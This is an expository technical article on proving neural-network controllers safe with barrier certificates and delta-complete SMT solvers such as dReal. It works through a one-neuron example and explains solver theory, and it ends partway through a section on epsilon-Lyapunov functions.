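# Verifying neural-network controllers with barrier certificates and delta-complete SMT solvers

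## Barrier certificates and neural-network controllers

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a dynamical system safe. It assigns each state a number that is zero or less where the system may start and positive where it must never go. Wherever the number is zero, it decreases as the system moves, so a trajectory that starts at zero or below can never reach the unsafe states. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) brought the idea to safety verification. Much of its appeal was that it does not require computing the system's trajectories.

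The mathematics behind barrier certificates dates to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo worked out when every trajectory that starts in a closed set stays in it. Other mathematicians rediscovered his theorem several times, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, count barrier certificates among the rediscoveries.

Engineers now train neural networks to steer vehicles and move robots, but a trained network comes with no argument for why it works. Testing helps, but it can't cover every state, because a state made of real numbers can take infinitely many values. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, warns that simulation alone may fail to uncover bad behaviour. A barrier certificate covers all the starting states, for unlimited time.

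### State, controller and closed loop

The *state* x is the list of numbers that determines what a system does next. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. The *vector field* f maps each state x to its time derivative x', so x' = f(x). A *trajectory* is a solution x(t) of this equation.

The machine being controlled, called the plant, also has an input u, such as a motor torque or a steering rate. Its equation is x' = p(x, u). A *controller* is a rule that picks u from the measured state. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) used barrier certificates to verify a neural-network controller in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*. They write the measurement as y = g(x) and the controller as u = h(y). Substituting these into the plant's equation gives x' = p(x, h(g(x))), which has no free input. This system is the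 *closed loop*, written x' = f(x) for short. The certificate is a statement about the closed loop, not about the controller alone.

The *initial set* X0 contains every state in which the system may start, and the *unsafe set* U contains the states it must avoid. The goal is to prove that no trajectory from X0 ever reaches U.

The classical controller uses the linear law u = −Kx, where K is a matrix of constants called gains. One set of gains rarely suits a machine over its whole range. An aircraft's elevator, for example, has more effect at high speed than at low speed, so engineers tune the gains by hand at various speeds and altitudes and store them in a table called a *gain schedule*. In flight, the controller looks up the gains for the current operating point, usually blending neighbouring entries. Linear methods can analyse each entry separately, but this does not show how the aircraft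 behaves as it moves from one entry to the next.

A *feedforward neural network* replaces the table with a single formula, which it evaluates in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector V of outputs from the previous layer by a matrix W of *weights*, adds a vector b of *biases*, and applies a fixed function σ, the *activation*, to every entry of the result. The layer's output is σ(WV + b), and each entry of that output is one *neuron*. Training adjusts the weights and biases. After training they are constants, so the network is an ordinary function. A network with two inputs, one hidden layer of N neurons and one output has 4N + 1 constants, or 4,001 when N is 1,000.

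The two activations that matter most here are the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(v, 0) and is straight except for a kink at zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so solvers for linear arithmetic can handle it, whereas tanh needs a solver that supports exponentials. Both functions are locally Lipschitz, meaning their slope is bounded within any bounded region. If the plant and the measurement are also locally Lipschitz, exactly one trajectory leaves each state.

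### The three conditions and their proof

Let B be a differentiable function of the state and ∇B its gradient. By the chain rule, B changes along a trajectory at the rate ∇B(x)·f(x), the *Lie derivative* of B. Anyone can evaluate this rate at a given state without knowing the trajectory through it. The function B is a barrier certificate if

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X0,
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in U,
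3. ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0.

The proof follows Liu (2020), *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, with the sign of B reversed. Suppose a trajectory starts in X0 and is in U at some time T. Then B(x(0)) ≤ 0 and B(x(T)) > 0. Let s be the last moment before T at which B(x(t)) ≤ 0. Since B(x(t)) is continuous, it equals zero at s and is positive from then until T. But the Lie derivative at x(s) is negative, so B(x(t)) drops below zero immediately after s. This is a contradiction, so no such trajectory exists.

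Because T was arbitrary, the guarantee holds for all time. The argument also works from any state where B ≤ 0, not just those in X0, so the region B ≤ 0 is an *invariant set*, meaning that no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves.

Prajna and Jadbabaie originally wrote the decrease condition with ≤ 0 rather than < 0, but Liu notes that this weaker version is unsound. For example, take the system x' = 1 with initial states x ≤ −1, unsafe states x ≥ 1, and the proposed barrier B(x) = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where its gradient 3x² vanishes, so the Lie derivative there is 0 and the weak condition holds. Yet the trajectory from −1 passes through 0 and reaches the unsafe set after two time units. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) states Nagumo's theorem for smooth boundaries with "≤", but also requires the gradient to be nonzero wherever the function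 is zero. The strict inequality guarantees this, since a zero gradient would make the Lie derivative zero. Prajna adopted the strict inequality in his thesis a year after the original paper.

The thesis also gives an alternative condition that keeps "≤" but requires it at every state in the region of interest, not only on the boundary. This makes the set of valid certificates convex (a weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid), which helps an optimiser find one. However, the condition is much stricter, as the example below shows.

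Prajna defines safety only for trajectories that stay within a given set of states, the region of interest. If the surface B = 0 reaches the edge of that region, a trajectory could leave the region, go around the end of the barrier and re-enter on the unsafe side. A closed surface that lies wholly inside the region, such as an ellipse, prevents this.

Conversely, Liu proves that if a system stays safe under every disturbance up to some size δ, then a barrier function exists for any smaller disturbance. The result requires mild assumptions, mainly that the states the disturbed system can reach stay away from the unsafe set and its boundary. The proof does not show how to construct the function, which may be more complicated than a quadratic, so failing to find a quadratic one after many attempts is little evidence that the system is unsafe.

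### Which part is the neural network?

Networks enter this subject in two places, and it is easy to read a result about one as a result about the other.

Tuncali and colleagues use a neural network as the controller and a quadratic polynomial whose zero set is an ellipse as the certificate. The network is part of f, which appears only in the decrease condition. The checks on X0 and U therefore involve only the quadratic and some simple shapes, and the computation they require does not depend on the number of neurons.

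In a *neural barrier certificate*, B itself is a trained network, while the controller may be linear or absent. The network's zero set can take shapes that an ellipse cannot, but the network now appears in all three conditions and its gradient appears in the decrease condition. Even a single neuron makes the Lie derivative more complicated. For B(x) = a·tanh(wx + b) + d, it is a·w·(1 − tanh²(wx + b))·f(x), whereas for a quadratic like x² − c² it is 2x·f(x).

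Some researchers use neural networks for both the controller and the certificate. The decrease condition then multiplies the gradient of the certificate network by a vector field that contains the controller network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the two together so that the pair is easy to verify, and it also allows the plant model to be a network. A reported neuron count therefore means little unless the reader knows which network it refers to.

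### One neuron by hand

The smallest useful example has one state variable and one neuron. Let the plant be x' = x + u. Without control it is unstable: any nonzero x grows exponentially. Let the controller be u = −2 tanh(x), a network with a single tanh neuron of weight 1, an output weight of −2 and no biases. The closed loop is

x' = x − 2 tanh(x).

Suppose the system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and is unsafe once |x| ≥ 2. A candidate barrier certificate is B(x) = x² − c², for some c between 0.5 and 2. For any such c, B is at most 0 on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, so only the decrease condition remains to be checked. The boundary B = 0 consists of the points x = ±c, where the Lie derivative 2x(x − 2 tanh x) equals 2c(c − 2 tanh c).

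| c | input u at x = c | velocity x' at x = c | Lie derivative | is \|x\| ≤ c invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.523 | −0.523 | −1.05 | yes |
| 1.9 | −1.912 | −0.012 | −0.047 | yes |
| 1.95 | −1.921 | +0.029 | +0.11 | no |

The controller's gain explains the results in the table. The controller can be written as u = −kx, where the gain k = 2 tanh(x)/x depends on the state. The closed loop is then x' = (1 − k)x, so the state moves back towards zero exactly when k exceeds 1. The gain is about 2 near the origin, 1.52 at x = 1 and 1.007 at x = 1.9. At x = 1.95 it is 0.985, so the state moves away from zero. The gain falls because the neuron saturates, with tanh(x) levelling off while the plant's x term keeps growing.

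The crossover is where c = 2 tanh(c), at about c = 1.915. Both endpoints of that interval are equilibria, so the interval is invariant, but the Lie derivative there is exactly 0 and the candidate fails the strict condition. Rejecting it is reasonable, because even a slight constant outward push would carry the state out of the interval. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) gives another example of an invariant set that loses invariance under an arbitrarily small perturbation of the system.

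We can measure the robustness of the other intervals by adding a disturbance d to the closed loop, which gives x' = x − 2 tanh(x) + d. The interval |x| ≤ c stays invariant for every disturbance smaller in size than 2 tanh(c) − c, which is 0.52 for c = 1 and only 0.012 for c = 1.9. The best choice is c = 0.88, which tolerates 0.53. The candidates with c = 1 and c = 1.9 both prove the same safety claim about the undisturbed system. The difference in *margin*, the amount by which the condition holds at its tightest point, matters when a computer with finite precision checks the condition.

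Short simulations would miss some failures near this borderline. A trajectory from x = 1.916 eventually fails, but it takes about 5.3 time units to reach 2. After three units it has only reached 1.927, so a tester who stops each run then would record a pass.

In this example, the convex alternative, which requires a non-positive Lie derivative everywhere, is a much stronger condition. The Lie derivative of x² − c² does not depend on c and is positive at every x beyond 1.915. Every quadratic in this family therefore fails the alternative test on a region of interest such as |x| ≤ 2, including the one with c = 1, which comfortably passes the boundary test.

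Finally, the case c = 1.95 shows how a barrier certificate differs from a *control barrier function*, which applies to a plant whose input is still free. Ames and colleagues require only that some allowed input satisfy the barrier inequality at each state. Suppose the actuator can deliver any input between −2 and 2. At x = 1.95 the input −2 gives x' = −0.05, so the plant can be held inside |x| ≤ 1.95, and x² − 1.95² is a control barrier function (up to sign, since Ames and colleagues make the function positive on the safe side). It is not a barrier certificate for the closed loop, because the network supplies −1.921 where the plant needs −1.95 or lower. Ames and colleagues use control barrier functions to correct a controller while it runs. An optimiser makes the smallest change to the input that restores the inequality, so at x = 1.95 it would replace −1.921 with −1.95. Verification checks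 whether the controller is already adequate without changing it.

### Searching for a violation

With one state variable the boundary is two points, and a pocket calculator settles the matter. With two variables it is a curve, with more a surface, and no list of points will cover it. A solver turns the problem round and looks for a single state that breaks a condition:

- a state x in X0 with B(x) > 0;
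- a state x in U with B(x) ≤ 0;
- a state x with B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ 0.

If none of these three queries has a solution, all three conditions hold and B is a barrier certificate. Proving this requires an exhaustive search, because even a million random samples could miss a violation. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution, returns "unsat" only after it has ruled out every state.

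In the one-neuron example, the last query is x² = c² and 2x(x − 2 tanh x) ≥ 0. It has no solution for c = 1 and two solutions, x = 1.95 and x = −1.95, for c = 1.95. A solution refutes the candidate but does not settle whether the system is safe. The candidate with c = 1 proves that this system is safe from its initial set.

The functions in the formula determine which solvers can be used. If the vector field is polynomial and polynomial inequalities describe the sets, exact decision procedures exist, and Ghorbal and Sogokon present two. A tanh network is not polynomial, so Tuncali and colleagues use dReal, which accepts exponentials and trigonometric functions but allows a small numerical tolerance, delta, when it reports that a solution exists.

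Whether the search finishes in reasonable time depends on the network's size and depth, the number of state variables, and the plant equations. More neurons lengthen the formula for f, but the search still covers the same states. More layers nest more nonlinear functions, and any looseness in the solver's bounds on an inner layer carries through to the outer ones. More state variables enlarge the space to be searched. A uniform grid with 100 cells per axis has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. Nonlinear terms in the plant equations also slow the search, regardless of the controller, because the solver can bound a linear term exactly but a sine or a product of two variables only approximately.

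Claims about scalability that seem to conflict often refer to different kinds of growth. Tuncali and colleagues report that their method scales well with the number of neurons, which they varied from 10 to 1,000, always with one hidden layer and two state variables. Prajna also calls his method scalable, but he means that for polynomials of fixed degree, the computation needed to construct a certificate grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. His example is a NASA life-support system with ten continuous variables and six discrete modes. Li and colleagues, who are interested in neural systems with more state variables, write that SMT solvers and the older optimisation methods "typically scale poorly", which they attribute to those methods' limited ability to use graphics processors and parallel computation.

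## How a delta-complete solver answers a question about real numbers

For each of the three queries for a barrier certificate, the solver checks whether some state satisfies a few equations and inequalities over the real numbers. When the controller is a tanh network, no known algorithm provably answers every such query exactly. A *delta-complete* solver returns "unsat" only if no violating state exists. Otherwise it returns "delta-sat", which means that some state satisfies the constraints to within a tolerance delta (δ in formulas) chosen by the user, but may not be an exact violation.

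### Why exact solving breaks down

If a formula contains only polynomials, it can in principle be solved exactly. The standard method, *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*, divides the space of variables into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point per cell settles the question. *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* (Nalbach and Ábrahám, 2025) calls it the only complete algorithm in practical use. However, the number of cells can be doubly exponential in the number of variables. The doubly exponential function 2^(2^n), for example, equals 16 for n = 2 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6.

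Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. A formula with sine can therefore express the statement that a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and no algorithm can decide that in every case. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) notes that the problem is undecidable even with a single variable. For the exponential function, from which tanh is built, mathematicians have proved the problem decidable only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an open statement in number theory.

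Barrier queries usually cover a bounded region, which contains only finitely many integers, so the argument about sine does not apply directly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, left the bounded case with sine as an open question, though they thought it plausible that it is also undecidable. They did show that the bounded problem is undecidable if formulas may contain any computable number. Their construction takes a program and defines a number a as the sum of 2^(−t) over every time t at which the program has already halted, so a is zero exactly if the program never halts. Running the program long enough gives a to any desired precision, but deciding whether a = 0 would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

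The obstacle is deciding whether a number a is exactly zero, but we can always compute a to within δ/4. If the computed value exceeds δ/2, then a is not zero, and otherwise a is smaller than δ. A delta-complete solver applies the same idea to whole formulas.

### Delta-weakening and the two answers

In Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, the definition starts by rewriting every constraint as an equation f(x) = 0. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable that can't be negative. The *delta-weakening* of the formula replaces each f(x) = 0 by |f(x)| ≤ δ, so that g(x) ≥ 0 turns into g(x) ≥ −δ. The ranges of the original variables stay as they were. A solver is *delta-complete* if, for every formula whose variables have bounded ranges, it stops and correctly returns one of two answers:

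- **unsat**: the original formula has no solution;
- **delta-sat**: the delta-weakening has a solution.

Any solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one. If a real violation exists, "unsat" would be false, so the solver must return "delta-sat". If even the weakened formula has no solution, the solver must return "unsat". Some formulas have no solution but gain one when weakened. For these, both answers are true, and the solver may return either.

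In the one-neuron example, the decrease query is whether some x satisfies both x² − c² = 0 and 2x(x − 2 tanh x) ≥ 0. This query illustrates all three cases.

| c | δ | Does the query have a solution? | Does its weakening have one? | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | no | yes, x = 1.9 | unsat or delta-sat |
| 1.9 | 0.01 | no | no | unsat |
| 1.95 | any | yes, x = 1.95 | yes | delta-sat |

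At c = 1.9, the Lie derivative on the boundary is −0.047, which violates the original inequality but satisfies the weakened one, 2x(x − 2 tanh x) ≥ −0.1. With δ = 0.01, the weakened equation allows x between 1.897 and 1.903. The Lie derivative is at most −0.039 on that interval, so it doesn't satisfy the weakened inequality, which now requires at least −0.01.

The changeover is at about δ = 0.026, below the 0.047 margin on the boundary, because a positive δ weakens the equation as well as the inequality. The weakened equation allows x to lie slightly outside the boundary, at states where the Lie derivative is closer to zero.

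Under this definition, > and ≥ are nearly equivalent, because the weakened form of either constraint accepts values slightly below zero. A constraint of the form f(x) ≠ 0 no longer excludes anything, so a user can't remove a single troublesome point, such as an equilibrium, by writing x ≠ 0.

### What to do with a delta-sat answer

For a barrier query, "unsat" is the desired answer, and it is exact for any value of δ. "Delta-sat" can mean either a real violation or a point that satisfies the query only when its constraints are relaxed by δ.

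Along with "delta-sat", the solver can return a small box of values. The project page of dReal, the best-known delta-complete solver, gives the example of finding x, y and z between 0 and 10 such that sin(x) + cos(y) = z, with δ = 0.001. The output places x near 1.2474, y near 8.9294 and z near 0.0684, each in an interval less than 0.001 wide. Everywhere in this box, the two sides of the equation agree to within 0.001, so the weakened formula holds there, but it can also hold elsewhere.

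Evaluating the Lie derivative in a box returned for c = 1.9 would give values around −0.047, revealing the near miss. The other remedy is to lower δ and run the query again. For proving theorems, Gao and colleagues recommend accepting any "unsat" answer and otherwise retrying with a smaller δ.

The retries never end if the violation is real, but they do end if the query has no solution, the region is closed and bounded, the functions are continuous, and the constraints are equations or non-strict inequalities. In that case, at least one constraint fails by a positive amount at every state. The largest failure at each state varies continuously over the region, so it has a positive minimum, and the solver must return "unsat" for any δ below that minimum. For c = 1.9, the minimum is 0.026.

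A strict inequality can prevent a delta-complete solver from confirming a valid certificate, however small δ is. The candidate with c = 0.5 is a valid barrier certificate, but its boundary touches the edge of the initial set, |x| ≤ 0.5. The query "B(x) > 0 in the initial set" has no solution, yet x = 0.5 satisfies its weakening for every δ, so the solver could always return "delta-sat". Conditions with built-in margins avoid the problem. No general test can determine in advance whether a given δ is small enough. Gao and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable class of formulas, it is also undecidable whether weakening by δ changes a formula's truth value.

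Gao and colleagues argue that a system which a small perturbation would make unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This reason for taking near misses seriously is persuasive for bounded model checking, where the formula describes the system's own behaviour over a fixed number of steps. It is weaker for a barrier query, where the formula is about a candidate barrier. A near miss at c = 1.9 counts against that interval, but the candidate with c = 1 proves the same system safe with a comfortable margin.

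δ is not a physical disturbance either. Adding a push d to the velocity changes the Lie derivative of x² − c² by 2xd, so at x = 1.9 a δ of 0.1 corresponds to more than twice the push the interval can withstand. Multiplying B by 100 would change this correspondence without changing the barrier.

### Why a correct answer always exists

Gao and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem is decidable for all *computable* functions, those whose value a machine can calculate to any precision from a sufficiently precise input. These include polynomials, exponentials, sine, absolute value and maximum, as well as tanh and ReLU networks. On a closed, bounded region, such a function has a computable *modulus of continuity*, a rule that gives how close two inputs must be to keep their outputs within any chosen distance of each other.

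The proof checks a grid:

1. Use the modulus of continuity to find a distance ε such that no constraint function changes by δ/4 or more between two points closer than ε.
2. Lay a grid over the region so that every state lies within ε of a grid point.
3. At each grid point, compute every constraint function with an error below δ/8.
4. Count an equation as passed if the computed value is less than δ/2 in size.

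If the formula passes at some grid point, the true values there are below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8, so the point satisfies the delta-weakening and "delta-sat" is correct. If the formula fails at every grid point, some part of it fails at each one, with true values of at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8. Moving from a grid point to any nearby state lowers these values by less than δ/4, which leaves them above δ/8, so no state satisfies the formula and "unsat" is correct.

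In the one-neuron example, neither constraint function has a slope above 4 on the interval from −2 to 2, so δ = 0.01 requires a spacing of 0.000625 and about 6,400 points. With three state variables, the same spacing would require about 260 billion points, so the grid is useful only for the proof.

### How hard the relaxed problem is

The grid argument also shows that the relaxed problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The number of grid points is exponential, but each point takes few digits to write down and can be checked quickly. Gao and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete for formulas built from polynomials, exponentials and sine. They prove the lower bound by encoding Boolean satisfiability. Each true-or-false variable becomes a real variable with separate ranges for "true" and "false", far enough apart that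 a δ below 0.5 cannot make them overlap. The relaxed problem is therefore about as hard as Boolean satisfiability, which SAT solvers often solve in practice, though no known algorithm is fast in the worst case.

A formula can also contain solutions of differential equations. If the equations are Lipschitz continuous, the relaxed problem becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is strictly larger than NP. Barrier queries contain no such solutions, so they stay NP-complete as long as f consists of ordinary functions.

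The NP result assumes that every function in the formula belongs to a fixed finite collection, so a formula may not nest functions to arbitrary depth. This restriction matters for neural networks. Gao and colleagues point out that without it, the computation needed for evaluation can grow exponentially with the number of nested functions. For example, if each function in a chain needs its input to twice as many digits as its output, a chain of ten needs its first input to 1,024 times as many digits as its final output.

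The theorem covers any particular trained network, because such a network is a fixed function, but it does not bound how the difficulty grows as engineers add layers. Tanh layers are less demanding than the doubling chain, because a layer that can stretch differences by a factor of 4 needs only two more binary digits of input precision. Evaluating a deep network accurately therefore takes little computation. The search can be much harder, because ten such layers can stretch a difference about a million times, and the grid proof would then need a spacing a million times finer along every axis. This is a worst case, since saturated neurons flatten differences. Adding neurons to a single layer does not add another level of nesting, although it can still raise the slope.

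### Interval constraint propagation

dReal avoids a uniform grid. It searches with *interval constraint propagation*, which works on boxes of states and spends its effort only where a solution might be. The method keeps a list of boxes, at first just the whole region, and repeats four steps.

1. **Evaluate.** Take a box from the list and compute, for each constraint function, an interval that contains all its values on the box.
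2. **Prune.** Cut away parts of the box where some constraint can't hold. If nothing remains, drop the box.
3. **Branch.** If pruning makes no more progress and the box is still large, split it in two along one variable and put both halves on the list.
4. **Stop.** If a box survives pruning and is smaller than a set width ε, return "delta-sat". If the list becomes empty, return "unsat".

Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with the equation x − y² = 0, where x lies in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. For y in [2, 4], y² is at least 4, so x − y² is at most −2 and can't be zero. One pruning step therefore shrinks the range of y to [0, 2] without branching.

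The decrease constraint of the one-neuron example shows why branching is necessary. On the interval [1.8, 1.9], the expression 2x(x − 2 tanh x) ranges from −0.337 to −0.047, so no x there satisfies "≥ 0". Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds because it places 2 tanh x in [1.894, 1.912] and then bounds x − 2 tanh x by [1.8 − 1.912, 1.9 − 1.894] = [−0.112, 0.006]. Multiplying by 2x gives about [−0.43, 0.02], which includes positive numbers, so the solver can't drop the box.

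The estimate is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as if they could have different values. Splitting the interval at 1.85 tightens the estimate. The upper bound becomes −0.157 on the left half and −0.013 on the right, and the solver discards both halves.

In this example, the equation x² = 1.9² would have narrowed the interval to a single point anyway. With two or more state variables, the solver has to cover the whole boundary with boxes small enough to determine the sign of the Lie derivative on each box.

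With a suitable ε, the method is delta-complete exactly when its pruning operation meets three requirements. Gao and colleagues give a small counterexample for each requirement, showing what goes wrong without it.

- **Pruning never enlarges a box.** An operation that kept returning the initial box would make the search run forever.
- **On any box that survives, the computed interval for each constraint function contains zero.** Suppose pruning cut [−1, 1] down to the point 1 for the equation x² + 1 = 0. The solver would return "delta-sat", although x² + 1 is never below 1, so the answer is wrong for any δ below 1.
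- **Pruning never removes a true solution.** An operation that always emptied the box would return "unsat" for every formula.

The last of these requirements makes "unsat" trustworthy. The endpoints can be ordinary floating-point numbers as long as the solver rounds them outwards, so that the interval always contains the true values. Rounding then slows the search but does not make it wrong. The second requirement supports "delta-sat". If ε is small enough that no constraint function varies by δ across a box of width ε, and a function's interval contains zero, then every point in the box satisfies that function's weakened constraint.

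### Adding a SAT solver

Interval constraint propagation handles a list of constraints that must all hold at once. Formulas can also contain "or", for instance when a user joins the three barrier queries into one.

dReal passes the logical skeleton of such a formula to a *SAT solver*, a program that finds true-or-false assignments satisfying a logical formula. The SAT solver treats each equation or inequality as a plain true-or-false variable and proposes a set of them whose truth would make the whole formula true. Interval constraint propagation then searches for numbers that satisfy that set. If it finds a small enough box, the answer is "delta-sat". If it finds none, the SAT solver proposes another set, and once it has no more to propose, the answer is "unsat". Gao and colleagues prove that the combination is delta-complete exactly when the pruning operations are sound in the sense above.

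The same mechanism can represent a ReLU neuron with input v and output w as a choice between two cases: either v ≤ 0 and w = 0, or v ≥ 0 and w = v. A network with 100 such neurons has up to 2^100 combinations of cases, but a good solver should be able to rule out most of them in large groups.

### Searching for coefficients in the same formula

All these queries check a candidate whose coefficients are already fixed. One can also ask whether there are coefficients p such that the conditions hold for all states x. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) extended dReal to such "exists-forall" formulas in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*.

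Their algorithm keeps a box of possible coefficients and looks for a counterexample, a state b at which some coefficients in the box violate a condition. Good coefficients must satisfy the condition at every state, including b, so the algorithm can substitute b into the condition and use the resulting ordinary constraint on the coefficients to prune the box. Before substituting b, it uses a local optimiser to move b to where the violation is larger, which usually makes the pruning more effective.

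If a counterexample b in this loop nearly violates the condition but actually satisfies it, inserting b prunes nothing, and the search could return bad coefficients. Kong and colleagues therefore require each counterexample to violate the condition by at least ε > 0, and they run the counterexample search with a tolerance δ' smaller than ε, so any counterexample it finds is a real violation. If it finds none, the condition holds everywhere to within ε, which they keep below the overall δ. In their experiments, ε was 0.99δ and δ' was 0.98δ.

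In this setting, the desired answer is "delta-sat" rather than "unsat", which now proves that no coefficients in the box work. The coefficients returned with "delta-sat" may violate a condition by up to δ.

Two examples in the paper show the difference. In both, the solver searches for a quadratic *Lyapunov function*, which decreases along trajectories towards an equilibrium and so proves stability. For a damped pendulum, with x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −sin(x₁) − x₂, the formula requires each condition to hold by a margin of 0.5, and δ is 0.05. The margin is larger than the weakening, so the function that the solver found in 44 seconds, 35.7x₁² + 40.7x₁x₂ + 84.4x₂², meets the conditions outside the small disc around the equilibrium that the formula excludes. For the second system, a damped oscillator whose stiffness varies with time, the formula requires only "> 0" and "< 0" with the same δ, so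 "delta-sat" alone doesn't prove that the function meets the conditions. Someone would still have to run an ordinary check with the coefficients held fixed.

### dReal and its alternatives

Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) presented dReal, an open-source solver that accepts tanh directly. It uses δ = 0.001 by default. In the one-neuron example, this leaves the answer open only for candidates whose c is no more than about 0.0006 below the crossover at 1.915.

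Exact solvers are the better choice when a formula contains only polynomials, for instance when a ReLU network controls a polynomial plant and the barrier is quadratic. Their "sat" means a definite violation rather than a near miss. Z3 and Yices 2 use NLSAT, which guesses values for the variables and, when a guess fails, finds a whole region that fails for the same reason. Nalbach and Ábrahám report that cvc5 does better than both with a related method that covers the space with such regions. These methods still rely on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, so their worst case remains doubly exponential, and on their own they do not handle tanh or sine.

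A solver can be delta-complete without relying on intervals. Brauße, Korovin and colleagues (2021), in *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints*, analyse a solver that separates linear constraints from nonlinear ones. It picks a point that satisfies the linear constraints. If a nonlinear constraint fails there, the solver adds a linear constraint that excludes the point and a region around it. In one example, the nonlinear constraint is y ≤ 1/x, and the solver adds the constraint that x ≤ 12/19 or y ≤ 19/12. Two such constraints are enough to refute the formula.

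The original ksmt gives exact answers, whether satisfiable or unsatisfiable, but may run forever. The delta-complete version ensures that each excluded region has a minimum size, so only finitely many rejected points can fit into a bounded region and the search ends. It does not weaken linear constraints, so an initial or unsafe set with flat sides would keep its exact shape in a barrier query.

The newest competing solver, a prototype that Gallego-Hernández and colleagues built inside Yices 2, combines the two approaches. It first replaces sine and exponential terms so that only polynomials remain, then uses the exact solver to find candidate values. The prototype checks these values against the true functions with interval arithmetic and, if they fail, adds a polynomial constraint that rules them out. It can return "sat", "unsat" or "delta-sat", so it can sometimes distinguish a definite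 violation from a possible near miss. The query at c = 1.95 should be easy, since x = 1.95 solves the equation exactly and satisfies the inequality by 0.11.

The prototype outperformed the solvers dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT on 2,512 test formulas, both those with solutions and those without. The formulas come from a general collection published in 2018, so the ranking may not hold for the long formulas that large networks produce. The prototype has no built-in tanh, but one can write tanh(x) as (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1).

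dReal remains in use. *Finding Photonics Circuits via δ-weakening SMT* (2025) describes a search for optical circuits in which dReal either found approximate solutions where standard solvers found no exact one, or found them much faster. The same work counts timeouts and crashes as a third outcome, "unknown", which the theory does not have. A delta-complete solver always stops eventually, but a user with a time limit may never see the answer.

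The dReal software is ageing. Its installation instructions still refer to version 4.21.06.2, which appears from its number to date from June 2021, and its prebuilt Python packages only go up to Python 3.11. In *Descriptive Control Theory*, Gao (2014) described dReal's production of proofs that a separate theorem prover can check as an important feature. dReal's currently listed command-line options include one for printing a solution but none for printing a proof, so a user who relies on an "unsat" answer also has to trust dReal's code and IBEX, the interval library it uses.

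## Writing safety conditions that tolerate numerical error

A delta-complete solver is guaranteed to confirm a condition only when the condition holds by some margin. Textbook conditions for stability and safety come from pen-and-paper proofs, where inequalities don't need a margin. Some of these conditions can't hold with any margin, so no choice of δ guarantees that the solver will confirm them.

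The clearest case is a Lyapunov function V, which proves that a system is stable at an equilibrium. V must be positive, and its Lie derivative negative, everywhere except at the equilibrium. The system stands still at the equilibrium, so the Lie derivative is exactly zero there. By continuity, it is also close to zero at nearby states, which a solver with tolerance δ can't distinguish from violations.

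For the one-neuron system x' = x − 2 tanh(x), the function V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function on |x| ≤ 1, and its Lie derivative is about −2x² near the origin. The weakened search for a violation therefore accepts every x with 2x² ≤ δ, which includes all states within 0.022 of the origin for δ = 0.001 and within 0.0007 for δ = 10⁻⁶. Such an interval exists for every positive δ, so the solver can return "delta-sat" however small δ is.

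Barrier certificates cause less trouble because the decrease condition applies only on the surface B = 0, which normally avoids any equilibrium. If the strict inequality holds on a closed, bounded surface, a small enough δ lets the solver confirm it, as δ = 0.01 did for c = 1.9. Gao's claim in *Numerical Proofs in Nonlinear Control* that dReal "always gives spurious counterexamples" to this condition is therefore too strong. The problem does occur if the Lie derivative reaches zero somewhere on the surface, or if the surface touches the initial set. It also occurs with the convex version of the conditions, which covers every state in the region and so usually includes an equilibrium.

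### Leaving out a ball around the equilibrium

In 2019, Gao and six co-authors published conditions that tolerate numerical error. Their condition for stability makes no claim about behavior within a small distance ε of the equilibrium. Ordinary stability requires that, for every radius τ > 0, trajectories starting close enough to the equilibrium stay within τ of it. *ε-stability* requires this only for τ ≥ ε.

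A function V is an *ε-Lyapunov function* on a region D if there are a radius ε' < ε and positive constants α, β and γ, with β < α, such that

1. V(x) ≥ α at every state of D outside the ball of radius ε,
2. V(x) ≤ β at every state inside the ball of radius ε',
3. ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −γ at every state of D outside the ball of radius ε'.

A trajectory that starts in the inner ball never leaves the outer one. To reach the outer ball's edge, it would first have to leave the inner ball. V is at most β when it last does so and at least α at the outer edge, so V would have to rise in between. This is impossible because the trajectory is outside the inner ball for that whole stretch, and V can only fall there.

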